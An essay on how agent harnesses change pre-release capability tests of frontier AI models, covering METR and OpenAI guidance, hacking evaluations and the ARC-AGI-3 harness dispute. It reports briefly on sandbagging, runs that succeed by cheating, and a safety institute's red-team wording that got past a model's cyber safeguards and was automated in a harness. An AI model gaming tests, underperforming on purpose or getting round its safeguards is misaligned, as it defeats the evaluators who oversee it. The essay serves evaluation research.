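# Testing frontier AI models inside agent harnesses before release

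## What a harness is and what a pre-release test measures

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose models of their day. At their core, they take in text and produce text. Developers test what a model can do before releasing it, and outside evaluators often run their own tests. Some tests measure abilities that could cause serious harm, such as skill at breaking into computer networks. The results help the developer choose safeguards and decide whether to release the model.

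A harness, which some writers call a "scaffold", is the software around a model that runs it in a loop, supplies instructions and tools, manages its memory and ends the run. Much of the work people now give frontier models takes many steps. To repair a program, for example, a model needs to read files, run commands and react to the results, which it can't do without a harness. The same model can score very differently in two harnesses, so evaluators have to choose which one to test in, and they disagree about how to choose.

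### One small task, with and without a harness

Programmers use a model through an application programming interface (API). Their code sends a request to the developer's servers and gets a reply. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains that the prompt first becomes a series of tokens, which are numbers standing for words or pieces of words. The model uses these to generate new tokens, which become the text of the reply.

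Suppose a programmer sends the request "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts", where auth.ts is a file of login code. Under direct API access, meaning with little or no software around the model, the model does not have the file, so it can ask for the code or guess at common causes. If the programmer pastes the file in, the model can propose a correction but cannot check whether it works.

Anthropic uses the same request as an example in the documentation for its Agent SDK, a kit that lets programmers build on the loop inside Claude Code, the company's coding product. The harness first sends the model the request, standing instructions and a description of each available tool. The model replies with a tool call, which is text in a set format, to run the tests. The harness runs them, finds three failures, adds the output to the conversation and calls the model again. The second reply contains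 calls to read the program and its test file, and the harness adds the contents of both to the conversation. The third reply contains calls to edit the program and rerun the tests. The harness carries these out, and the three failing tests now pass. The fourth reply is a sentence reporting the fix. Because it contains no tool call, the harness treats the task as finished and stops.

OpenAI's coding product, Codex, works the same way. Bolin points out that it sends the whole history with every call, so the prompt keeps growing.

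A programmer can also limit the number of turns, which can change a test's result even when the model is the same. Anthropic notes that a limit of two would have ended the example run before the edit. With a limit of three, the program would work, but the run would end in an error with no closing message. A grader that runs the program's tests would then record a success, while one that looks for a final answer would record a failure.

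### The parts of a harness

*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent design, describes an agent as a pair, ⟨M, H⟩, where M is the model (or several models) and H is the harness. It splits H into six jobs: observation, context, control, action, state, and verification and governance. Readers of a test result will probably find a more concrete list easier to use: instructions, tools, context management, retries, checking and a stopping rule.

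Harnesses can give models very different instructions. *The Necessity of a Unified Framework for LLM Agentic Capabilities Evaluation* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares the prompts in two harnesses that test tool use. One prompt is about 200 words long and specifies only the output format. The other is about 2,000 words long and includes worked examples, a planning procedure and a replanning step. Harnesses also differ in how they interpret a model's tool calls. If a call contains a stray comma, a strict harness counts it as failed, while a lenient one repairs it and continues.

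A harness needs context management because every model has a context window, the amount of text it can take into account at one time. Instructions, tool descriptions, file contents and command outputs all take up room in it, and Bolin observes that an agent could exhaust it by making hundreds of tool calls in one turn. The harness then has to discard the oldest messages or use compaction, which replaces a long history with a shorter version meant to keep what the task needs. Both methods can lose information. In its guide to how Claude Code works, Anthropic warns that detailed instructions from early in a conversation may not survive compaction, and advises users to put lasting rules in a separate file.

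Retries and checking deal with mistakes. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) gives the example of a harness that saves the state of the work and retries failed actions, which lets a model finish a task it never completes in a simpler harness. Checking can mean running a program's tests, as in the login example, or having a second model review the work. The stopping rule may be the model's own last message, a limit on turns or spending, or a token budget, which caps the amount of text, counted in tokens, that a model may process in one attempt.

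### From a single prompt to a team of agents

Many setups fall between direct API access and a full product. A minimal loop is only slightly more elaborate than a single prompt. SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real faults in open-source Python software, uses such a loop in one of its comparisons. Every model works in a harness called mini-SWE-agent, which offers a command line and "just a simple ReAct agent loop". ReAct is a common pattern in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting. Through the command line, the model can read files, change them and run programs.

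A loop can also use context features that the model's developer provides. A developer's harness is a product, such as Codex or Claude Code, that the developer builds and tunes for its own model. Codex, for instance, adds instructions for each model, a planning tool and automatic compaction.

Some harnesses are built for a single kind of task. In March 2026 Anthropic published an engineer's account of a harness for designing web pages. One agent builds the page, and another opens it in a browser, grades it against four written criteria and sends back a critique. The engineer ran this cycle 5 to 15 times per page, and full runs took up to four hours.

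The same engineer then built a team of three agents (a planner, a builder and a tester) to write whole applications. The engineer gave a single agent and the team, both running Claude Opus 4.5, the same short request for a tool to make retro video games. The single agent produced an application in which the game's characters did not respond to the controls. The team produced a game the engineer could play, but it cost more than 20 times as much. This was one request, judged by the person who designed the harness, so it illustrates what a harness can add but does not measure how much it usually adds.

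However, adding more to a harness does not always improve it. An earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, tended to wrap up its work too soon as its context window filled, so the engineer's previous harness cleared the window at intervals and started a fresh agent with a handover note. Opus 4.5 mostly did not stop early, and the engineer removed the resets. With Opus 4.6, the engineer also stopped dividing the work into short stages. Each component was based on an assumption about what the model could not do alone, and those assumptions went out of date within months. An evaluator who reuses last year's harness on a new model may therefore include parts that no longer help, or leave out parts that the new model could use.

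The phrase "direct API access" can also mislead, because it suggests that products reach the model by some other route. Codex itself sends its requests to OpenAI's Responses API, which outside programmers can use too. Some context features are also API settings. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) covers compaction and retained reasoning, which keeps a model's private reasoning available to it in later steps. Anthropic has similar settings. Its *Compaction overview* includes a form of compaction that takes one extra parameter on an ordinary request, and its *Context editing* describes settings that clear old tool results or old reasoning. Two evaluators who both test "through the API" can therefore have very different setups, and one may have most of what the product has while the other has almost none of it.

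### What a test before release is for

Developers run many tests to improve their products, but they test for dangerous abilities to see whether a model has reached a capability threshold, a level of ability at which a developer or a rule requires extra safeguards or delays release. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, some developers have published safety frameworks that specify in advance which capabilities would pose intolerable risk without sufficient safeguards. Its example is the ability to help people with basic technical backgrounds create and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

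A developer may release a model with too little protection if a test places it below a threshold that it actually reaches. If the test overestimates the model, the developer spends money on unnecessary safeguards or holds back a useful product.

In older tests, an evaluator asked the model a question and marked its answer. Testing an agent requires more setup. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the agent harness, which lets the model act, from the "evaluation harness", which hands out the tasks, records each run and grades it. On this account, a test of an agent evaluates "the harness and the model working together".

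Elicitation means drawing out the best performance a model can give on a task, and much of it consists of adjusting the harness. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, describes its process in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Its staff first try a new model on a small set of development tasks. They use these to choose a harness, which may be a simple ReAct loop or a product such as Codex or Claude Code, and to fix failures caused by the setup. Then they run the model six times on each task in a separate, larger set, up to a limit on tokens and time. Afterwards they check whether the token budget was large enough and whether any runs succeeded by cheating, meaning that the model exploited a flaw in the test or broke its rules instead of doing the task. The process usually takes at least one to two weeks.

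Under-elicitation occurs when a test setup keeps a model from showing an ability it has. Evaluators can adjust the setup to reduce this, but it is hard to know when to stop. In its 2024 guidance, METR asked evaluators to explain every failed run and to separate real failures from those that better elicitation might remove. The failures it allowed them to accept included those that remained after they had dealt with the five biggest sources of failure on the development tasks. That rule is reasonable for a team with limited time, but it doesn't show how much a sixth or seventh fix would have improved the model's performance.

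METR reports many of its results as time horizons, which it introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, where length is the time a skilled person takes. To find it, METR times human experts on most of its tasks, fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time, and reads off where the curve crosses 50% or 80%. The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long the model can work unattended, and a 50% horizon of two hours does not mean that the model has an even chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5, for example, has a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but METR reports that on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third and had mixed results on the rest.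 Since May 2026, METR has warned that it cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with its current tasks.

### The score and the decision

A little notation makes the central difficulty easier to see. Let S(M, H, B) be the rate at which model M succeeds at some dangerous kind of task in harness H with budget B. A test estimates S for one harness and one budget, or for a few. After release, other people choose H and B, and some of them will put more work into the harness than the evaluator had time for. What matters for a capability threshold is something closer to

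max S(M, H, B), taken over the harnesses and budgets that a capable user could realistically obtain.

If the tested setup is one of these, the maximum is at least that setup's score, S, but the score doesn't show how much higher the maximum is. So a test without cheating or other errors gives a lower bound, apart from chance variation between runs. The set of harnesses also keeps growing after the test, as the engineer's revisions for each new Claude model suggest. OpenAI recommends that when scores are still rising as the budget grows, evaluators describe the result as "performance under that harness and budget", not as a ceiling. That wording is accurate, but a developer still has to make a decision about the model as other people will use it.

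Evaluators and developers have taken three views on which harness to use. Some would test each model in the strongest harness that a capable user could credibly build, because the model may not show the ability they are looking for in a weaker one. Others want one standard harness for every model, usually a simple one, because otherwise nobody can tell whether a difference in scores comes from the models or the harnesses. A third group thinks a simple but competent harness is enough, because elaborate additions help little once the model has workable tools, adequate memory and a sufficient budget.

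## The case for testing in the strongest credible harness

A weak harness widens the gap between a test score and what capable users could later get from the same model. In its May 2026 playbook for outside evaluators, OpenAI calls avoidable under-elicitation "a measurement failure", because the score then does not measure the capability in question.

The word "avoidable" limits the requirement to the tools and budget that a capable user would reasonably use, so the evaluator has to decide who that user is. Testing what a teenager could do with a model would need a much simpler harness than testing what a government hacking unit could do.

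### How a harness turns failures into successes

Long tasks give a model many chances to go wrong. If a model trying to break into a practice network makes a small mistake in a command, the harness returns the error message and the model can correct itself. If the harness also saves the state of the work, the model can redo that one step instead of starting over, and a password from step 6 is still available at step 25. Rerunning the finished attack can then expose a false success.

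These repairs matter more than one might expect, because errors compound. Take a task of 30 steps, suppose the model gets each step right 95% of the time, and suppose that one wrong step ruins the task. The chance of finishing is

0.95^30 ≈ 0.21, or about 21%.

Now put the same model in a harness that catches and repairs four errors in five. The error rate per step falls from 5% to 1%, and the chance of finishing becomes

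0.99^30 ≈ 0.74, or about 74%.

The effect depends heavily on the length of the task. The same harness raises the success rate only from 86% to 97% on a three-step task, but from 0.6% to 37% on a 100-step task. If these figures are roughly right, a weak harness distorts results most on long tasks, and an evaluator who compares harnesses only on short tasks may wrongly conclude that the choice of harness hardly matters.

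The calculation assumes that the steps are independent, but in real agents an error at one step makes an error at the next more likely. *Agents Built From Alloys* (Ziegler, 2025) describes an agent that the security firm XBOW uses to find weaknesses in websites. XBOW usually stops it after 80 actions, because by then a new agent does better than one carrying "the misunderstandings and false assumptions accumulated over time". A harness that only retries within the same conversation will not correct these errors, because no error message shows the model that its theory of the website is wrong.

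Errors may also cluster in certain tasks. Suppose the model makes no errors on half of its 30-step tasks and errs on 10% of steps in the other half. The average error rate is still 5%, but the overall success rate is 52% without repairs and 77% with them, so the harness adds about 25 percentage points instead of 53. The simple calculation shows why a harness could matter a great deal, but its effect on a particular model has to be measured.

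### METR's guidelines of 2024

METR set out much of this view two years before OpenAI's playbook. In its March 2024 guidelines, it aimed for a score that represents what a model could do after a plausible amount of improvement by others. METR gave three reasons not to test the model only as it stood. Someone might retrain the model after stealing it or after its developer publishes it. If many people use a model, some will find prompts and tools that the evaluator did not think of. A developer could also adjust a model to fail the tests while keeping the ability they measure. This is harder to get away with if the evaluator is trying to make the model succeed.

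The guidelines therefore called for the best available harness. At a minimum, it had to let the model reason in writing, use a command line and manage tasks too long for its context window. Evaluators with several versions were to report the highest-scoring one.

METR then sorted the remaining failures by how easily someone could remove them. "Spurious" failures have a simple fix that works on nearly any task. One example is an agent that submits its answer without checking it, despite having plenty of budget left. Another is a refusal on ethical grounds, which a small amount of retraining would probably remove. The evaluator should fix such failures and run the task again, or even count the run as a success. "Real" failures have no obvious fix, and evaluators may leave them in the score after an honest attempt to reduce them. With "tradeoffs", the third group, a change that helps on one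 task may hurt on another. For example, an agent that checks every step may run out of tokens.

Refusals can make a raw score very misleading. In one set of hacking challenges that *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) covers, Claude Fable 5 scored 0% because it refused all 117 attempts before using any tools. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 90.6% of its attempts and scored 9.4%, so it apparently solved everything it agreed to try. Both scores are weak evidence of what the model could do for someone who got past the refusals.

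The line between spurious and real failures can shift as harnesses improve. In 2024, METR cited the difficulty of compressing everything important from a long task into the context window as an example of a real failure. Compaction now does this fairly well for some models. An evaluator who followed METR's guidelines could therefore have attributed to the model a limit that a later harness would remove. METR did allow for this, since its definition of real failures includes those that would take a lot of work on the harness to fix. It also described its recommendations as "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses", and had not yet carried out a full evaluation using this method.

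At the end, the evaluators were to declare that they knew of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically. METR suggested testing that declaration afterwards by having another team try to improve it. An outside evaluator can make such a declaration only if the developer shares what it knows. When METR evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in 2025, its listed assumptions included OpenAI's assurance that it had shared any technique known to improve performance drastically.

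### OpenAI's playbook of 2026

OpenAI asks evaluators to decide what they want to claim before choosing a harness. To claim that a system can do a certain kind of task, they should use the strongest credible harness and report the budget, the cost and their reasons for thinking the setup realistic. To claim that one system outperforms another, they should hold the tasks, scoring and budget fixed and use either one shared harness or a set of standard harnesses chosen in advance.

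A test of whether a model's safeguards will withstand misuse should use the kind of harness an attacker would build. OpenAI gives an example from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. While testing GPT-5.5, AISI's experts found a way of wording requests that got past the model's safeguards on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. They then used Codex to build a harness that inserted this wording automatically and kept it in place from turn to turn. Testing the safeguards only by typing requests into a chat window would not have shown how easily an attacker could automate the method. OpenAI also cautions that a test can overstate the danger if it gives the attacker too large a budget.

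OpenAI's main evidence for capability claims comes from its cyber ranges, simulated networks where a model has to plan an attack and chain several break-ins together. GPT-5.5 performed better on them when the harness used compaction. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) had already given a possible reason, which is that compaction let an earlier model keep making progress on long hacking challenges "instead of collapsing when the window fills".

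The GPT-5.5 result is good evidence of the harness's effect because the model and tasks stayed the same while the harness changed. However, OpenAI was testing its own model on its own tasks. It has worked on making its coding models use compaction well, so another company's model might gain less, and OpenAI limits its conclusion to "certain models". Still, GPT-5.5's users can use compaction, so a test without it would have measured a weaker system than the one they got. OpenAI uses the same reasoning in its complaint about the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark.

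Even a very high score can understate what a model can do. In the April 2026 system card for GPT-5.5 (the safety report published with the model), OpenAI reported that the model passed 14 of 15 range scenarios, with a pass requiring at least one success in 16 attempts, but still described its evaluations as a lower bound.

OpenAI also asks outside evaluators to use Codex as a "common floor" when testing its models' capabilities. They may build something stronger, but OpenAI asks them to run at least a baseline in the harness that users are likely to have, rather than rely only on a stripped-down interface. OpenAI does benefit if Codex becomes the standard harness for evaluations, but a higher score on a test for dangerous abilities is more likely to increase its costs than to attract customers.

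### GPT-5 and the XBOW result

GPT-5 seems at first to show clearly how a weak harness can hide a model's abilities. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published on August 7, reported modest hacking ability. The main reasoning version of GPT-5 did about as well as o3, an older OpenAI model, on more than 100 capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks into a prepared target to retrieve a hidden string of text. The same version of GPT-5 solved none of five cyber-range scenarios unaided, in 30 attempts at each. OpenAI concluded that the GPT-5 models did not reach its threshold for high cyber risk.

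Irregular, an outside security company then called Pattern Labs, reached a similar conclusion. It tested GPT-5 with 50 turns per challenge, using methods meant to bring out the model's best performance. GPT-5 solved 17 of 18 easy challenges, 8 of 14 medium ones and none of the 4 hard ones. It did better than o3, but Irregular judged that it would be of limited help to a moderately skilled attacker. Irregular also described moments when the model identified the right approach but did not pursue it, sometimes because it judged the approach unlikely to work.

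A week later, De Moor and Ziegler (2025) reported what sounded like a very different result in *XBOW Unleashes GPT-5's Hidden Hacking Power, Doubling Performance*. With GPT-5, XBOW's agent hacked nearly twice as many live targets in the same time as before. On XBOW's internal benchmark, its success rate rose from 55% to 79%, and the median number of actions it needed to produce a working attack fell from 24 to 17. De Moor and Ziegler credited the gains to the XBOW platform, which provides tools designed for language models, a team of specialised agents and a coordinator to direct them.

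The doubling XBOW reported is the gain from using a newer model in the same harness. XBOW compared its agent running on GPT-5 with the same agent running on two older models, Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini, which took turns at random within one conversation. In the notation used earlier, with X for XBOW's platform, it compared S(GPT-5, X) with S(Sonnet and Gemini, X). Measuring what the platform adds to GPT-5 would require comparing S(GPT-5, X) with S(GPT-5, some simpler harness) on the same targets, and XBOW published no such comparison.

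OpenAI's results cannot fill the gap, because OpenAI used different tasks. It also gave GPT-5 a Linux computer with common hacking tools and a harness that ran the model's commands, so de Moor and Ziegler were wrong to say that it tested the model "in isolation". XBOW sells the platform it credits, so it has a reason to prefer this explanation to the simpler one that GPT-5 is better at hacking than its predecessors. De Moor and Ziegler wrote that it was too early to say why GPT-5 worked so well in their system.

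OpenAI's tests showed hardly any progress from o3 to GPT-5, but XBOW, which had got little out of o3, saw its largest improvement up to then when it switched to GPT-5. XBOW's harness may have used abilities that OpenAI's did not, or its tasks may have been better at telling the two models apart. A later result also suggests that GPT-5 was better at hacking than the system card implied. In *GPT-5 at CTFs*, Reworr, Petrov and Volkov (2025) entered it in elite capture-the-flag contests, and it finished 25th in one of the hardest of the year, ahead of 93% of the human competitors. But these contests used different challenges from OpenAI's and XBOW's tests, so they don't isolate the effect of the harness either.

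XBOW had published a cleaner measurement of a harness effect a month earlier. Ziegler compared two ways of using the same two models, with two attempts at each challenge. At least one attempt succeeded on 57.2% of challenges when one used Sonnet 4.0 and the other used Gemini 2.5, and on 68.8% when both attempts switched between the two models as they ran. Changing only how the models were combined added more than 11 points. An evaluator who tests one model at a time will miss this gain, although any user with an account for each model could get it.

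### One model in five harnesses

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, December 2025) is a better test of what a harness does for GPT-5. In the study, AI agents and ten human professionals looked for weaknesses in a university's live network of about 8,000 machines. The researchers ran GPT-5 in four existing harnesses and in ARTEMIS, which they built themselves. In ARTEMIS, a supervisor assigns work to other agents, and a separate component checks each finding before submission. ARTEMIS also saves summaries of its progress so that it can clear its context and continue.

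| Harness running GPT-5 | Findings submitted | Valid findings | Total score | Course of the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARTEMIS | 11 | 6 | 53.2 | Ran for 16 hours; only the first 10 counted |
| Codex | 7 | 4 | 38.6 | Stopped in under 20 minutes |
| CyAgent | 5 | 4 | 19.4 | Stopped in under 2 hours |
| Incalmo | 0 | 0 | none | Stalled while exploring the network |
| MAPTA | 0 | 0 | none | Refused the task |

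GPT-5 outscored half of the professionals when run in ARTEMIS, two of them in Codex, and none in CyAgent, a simpler single-agent harness. The same model refused the task in MAPTA but not in ARTEMIS. ARTEMIS's advantage almost vanished on short capture-the-flag tasks, where GPT-5 solved 48.6% in ARTEMIS and 45.9% in CyAgent, a difference that Lin and colleagues attribute to chance. One would expect this pattern if a harness mainly prevents errors from compounding. The researchers likewise think that ARTEMIS improves planning and execution but adds nothing to the model's knowledge of security.

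The evidence is weak, though. ARTEMIS's designers ran the comparison themselves, with only one run per harness, and ARTEMIS produced six valid findings to Codex's four. The score gives extra weight to severe and technically difficult findings, so a single one can change it substantially. ARTEMIS also worked for far longer. That could count as a strength of the harness, since the others could not keep going for ten hours, but some of the gain may simply come from using more computing.

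If the result holds up, it supports OpenAI's request to treat Codex as a floor, since Codex did better than the simpler CyAgent. It also shows why testing should not stop at Codex. Even ARTEMIS probably fell short of what GPT-5 could do. When the researchers gave it hints of varying strength about four weaknesses that humans had found and it had missed, it found each one at least once. A skilled person working with the model could supply such hints, and a better harness might too.

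### The objection from comparability

When evaluators tune the harness for each model, it becomes hard to compare results across models. In August 2025, Irregular gave GPT-5 fifty turns per challenge. By December, according to OpenAI, it was giving GPT-5.2-Codex up to 1,000 turns, with automatic compaction. The average success rate rose from 49% to 79% on simulated network attacks, and from 35% to 80% on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Irregular had also dropped the easy challenges. GPT-5.2-Codex may well have been much better at hacking than GPT-5, but nobody can tell from these figures how much of the rise came from the model and how much from the extra turns and compaction.

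Results also depend on how much effort goes into tuning. If one developer spends a month on its harness and another spends a day, the first developer's model may score higher for that reason alone. OpenAI concedes that the ideal, a separate harness optimised for every model and task, is impractical.

Its reply is that the two kinds of test support different claims. Evaluators who tune a harness for each model should present the result as a comparison of whole systems, and those who want to compare models should use the same harness for all of them. OpenAI praises METR's time horizons as an appropriate use of a fixed setup. A standard harness can understate what a model can do, and results from tuned harnesses can be useless for ranking models, but neither is a fault if the evaluator claims only what the test supports.

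I think this reply works when a threshold is absolute. To find out whether a model can take over a certain kind of network, an evaluator does not need to know how last year's model would have done in the same harness. But developers often argue that a model is safe by comparing it with an earlier one. Part of OpenAI's case for GPT-5 was that it performed about as well as o3, which was already on the market. Such an argument needs both comparability and strong elicitation, and the only way to get both is to run the older model again in the newer harness. METR did something like this when it re-evaluated models after moving its time-horizon tests to new software and a larger set of tasks.

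## The case for one standard harness, and the ARC-AGI-3 dispute

Evaluators who use one standard harness for every model can compare a new model's score directly with last year's scores. They don't have to spend time and money rerunning old models whenever a harness improves.

The main attraction of a standard harness is that it lets an evaluator credit a difference in scores to the models. Suppose the developers of models A and B have built harnesses H_A and H_B for them, and H is a standard harness. Leaving budgets aside, the gap between the two tuned scores has two parts:

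S(A, H_A) − S(B, H_B) = [S(A, H) − S(B, H)] + [g(A) − g(B)]

Here g(A) is what A gains from its own harness, S(A, H_A) − S(A, H), and g(B) is the same for B. An evaluator who tests each model only in its developer's harness can measure the total but can't separate it into the two brackets. Testing both models in H gives the first bracket. A developer then can't move up the ranking by spending more on its harness, and if the code is public, anyone can rerun the comparison.

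A simple harness can also expose weaknesses that a tuned one hides. If the harness reruns a program's tests after every edit, the evaluator can't tell whether the model would have done so on its own.

The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that François Chollet and Mike Knoop founded in 2024, built its ARC-AGI-3 benchmark around this view. ARC-AGI-3 does not test dangerous abilities, but a dispute over its harness led ARC Prize to publish scores for the same model in two harnesses, on the same games and at six levels of reasoning effort.

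### How the games work

ARC-AGI-3 consists of 135 puzzle games that ARC Prize designed to be unlike existing ones. The player sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells and has at most seven kinds of action: five keys, an undo and a click on a cell. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones, so the player has to explore, work out the rules and remember them.

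ARC Prize published 25 of the games as a demonstration. It uses 55 "semi-private" games to test frontier models through their developers' APIs, and keeps the last 55 for a competition.

The score measures how efficiently a model learns. The ARC Prize Foundation (2026), in *ARC-AGI-3*, defines the score for a completed level as

(h / a)²,

where a is the number of actions the model took and h is a human baseline from tests on members of the public. A cap limits the credit for beating the baseline. A model that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%, not 50%. ARC Prize also stops a model that has used five times the typical human number of actions on a level, so the lowest score for a completed level is about 4%. A harness that makes a model explore the same things again therefore hurts its score in two ways, through the squared penalty and through the cut-off.

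At release in March 2026, the best frontier model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50% on the semi-private games.

### Why ARC Prize chose a generic harness

ARC Prize wants its official leaderboard to help the public judge how close frontier models are to human-level general intelligence. It compares testing a model to testing a person who walks into its testing centre with no briefing. A designer who has studied the games can write strategies into the harness, and the score then partly measures the designer's intelligence. As an extreme example, ARC Prize released a harness that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves.

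The official harness therefore gives every model the same short instructions and no tools. They tell the model it is playing a game and should win, ask for an exact action, and add, "Your entire reply will be carried to the next turn."

ARC Prize also hired researchers, who could see only three of the public games, to build general harnesses, and then tested these harnesses on the whole public set. On a variant of one game, TR87, Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without a harness and 97.1% with one from Duke University. On another, BP35, it scored 0.0% with and without the harness. ARC Prize concludes that gains on games the builders had seen do not carry over to games they had not seen.

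The TR87 example does not fit that conclusion well, because TR87 is not one of the three games that ARC Prize lists as available to the builders. It seems to show a harness working on an unseen game. Together, the two results show that a harness can help enormously on one game and not at all on another, which is a good reason not to read a harness-assisted score as a measure of general ability.

The simple harness also let ARC Prize study how models fail. *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reviews 160 replays and reasoning traces from two models that had scored 0.43% and 0.18%. Most often, a model noticed what an action did but failed to build a theory of the game from it. In one game, Opus 4.7 had identified by its fourth move that one key rotated a container, and by its sixth that another poured paint, but it never worked out that it should rotate the container before pouring.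 The models also mistook new games for old ones such as Tetris and Breakout. A model could also win a level without understanding why. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of one game in 37 actions with a wrong idea of what clicking did, then got stuck on the second level, where that mistake mattered.

A tuned harness could hide these faults. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, which lists self-reported scores from outside builders, includes a harness called Retrodict. It makes the model check each theory of the rules against the recorded history before it makes another move. Retrodict's builder reports 99.9% on the public games. The harness is useful to anyone who wants the games solved, but its score doesn't show whether the model would have checked its theories on its own.

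### What GPT-5.6 Sol could not remember

In July 2026 ARC Prize reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, then a record. Two weeks later Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%. The Decoder reported that ARC Prize credited the lead to stronger logical reasoning. OpenAI was puzzled by its model's result because GPT-5.6 Sol had solved open problems in mathematics and finished a Pokémon game. ARC Prize's account of how GPT-5.5 had failed prompted OpenAI staff to look at GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts, and they traced much of the confusion to the harness.

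On each turn, GPT-5.6 Sol reasons in private and then writes a visible reply containing its move. The official harness kept the reply but discarded the reasoning. The model could later see its past moves and brief notes, but not the plans and inferences behind them, so it had to work out the game again before every move.

The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters (rolling truncation). A grid has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell and with no other text, that limit holds only about 42 grids. Games can go on much longer (ARC Prize's study of Opus 4.7 discusses move 227 of one attempt), so a model could lose the early moves in which it had learned what the controls did.

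OpenAI rebuilt the harness on its Responses API and turned on two settings, retained reasoning and compaction. Retained reasoning let the model read its earlier thoughts before the next move. To use it, the programmer only has to pass along the identifier of the previous response. Compaction replaced truncation, so the model kept more of what it had learned as a game went on. OpenAI trains its models to work with both settings and uses both in ChatGPT and Codex.

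On the 25 public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens. The model spent less time thinking before each move because it no longer had to interpret the game from scratch. Since it used fewer tokens, OpenAI's higher score is hard to attribute to more computing alone.

Because the scoring formula is squared, the gain in score may overstate the change in behaviour. If GPT-5.6 Sol had completed the same levels in both harnesses, using about 41% fewer actions would have raised its score this much. But it also got further, and OpenAI shows it completing all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had solved any level beyond the first. OpenAI does not report how much each setting contributed.

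Many people have quoted a rise from 7.8% to 38.3%, but the two scores are for different sets of games. The 7.8% is for the semi-private games in the official harness, and the 38.3% is for the public games with the new settings. On the same games, the score rose by a factor of 2.9, not 4.9. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* makes the same mistake when it compares 38.3% with Opus 5's official 30.2%.

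There is also no safe way to convert one kind of score into the other. The *ARC-AGI-3* report describes the public games as materially easier than the private ones, which fits GPT-5.6 Sol's higher score on the public games (13.3%, against 7.8%). But the testing policy that ARC Prize later published describes the public games as harder than the semi-private ones.

OpenAI's diagnosis also casts some doubt on ARC Prize's earlier study of failures. ARC Prize had found that GPT-5.5 kept dropping the right idea and drifting from one theory of a game to another, as one would expect of a model that cannot see its earlier reasoning. Forgetting explains the failures of Opus 4.7 less well, since that model tended to adopt a wrong theory and stick to it.

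### GPT-6 Astra in both harnesses

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, ARC Prize itself tested the model in two harnesses. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the Standard harness as a minimal interface, the same for every provider, in which the model selects which notes to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness uses the context features that the model's developer designed, which for Astra were the two from July, retained reasoning and compaction. The scores below are for the semi-private games.

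| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Cost | Provider Adapter | Cost | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 | 61.5 |

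These results are stronger evidence than OpenAI's from July, because ARC Prize ran both harnesses and has no product to defend. The harness mattered more than the reasoning effort. In the adapter, Astra scored 96.7% with reasoning switched off, 34 points more than at maximum effort in the Standard harness. The adapter was also cheaper at every effort level. On the games that Astra solved in both harnesses at the same effort, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens and were about 3.7 times as fast.

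The figures usually quoted, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from maximum effort in one harness and high effort in the other. The gap between the harnesses is 36 points when both use maximum effort and 80 points when both use low effort. An evaluator who tested Astra only at low effort in the Standard harness would have seen it fail most of the games, although changing two settings available to any customer would have let it solve nearly all of them.

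Oddly, the bottom row shows that Astra did twice as well in the Standard harness with no reasoning as with low reasoning. ARC Prize runs each configuration only once, so this may be partly chance. It may also be that a model with no private reasoning has to work things out in its visible reply, which the harness keeps. At low effort, the model does some of this work in private reasoning, which the harness discards.

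The same row suggests that retained reasoning cannot explain the whole gap. If reasoning was off, the model had no private reasoning to retain, yet the adapter still added 61.5 points. Compaction is the most likely source of that gain, since it could let the model keep what it had learned early in a long game. This is a guess, because ARC Prize did not test the two features separately.

The budget was less uniform than the harness. ARC Prize's testing policy limits spending to $10,000 per run, but all twelve Astra runs cost more.

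### Had the Standard harness changed since July?

After the launch, many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. The technology news site TNW did too, and later corrected itself. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the 7.8% came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%. That is still a large improvement, but the two scores are comparable only if the harness stayed the same between July and September.

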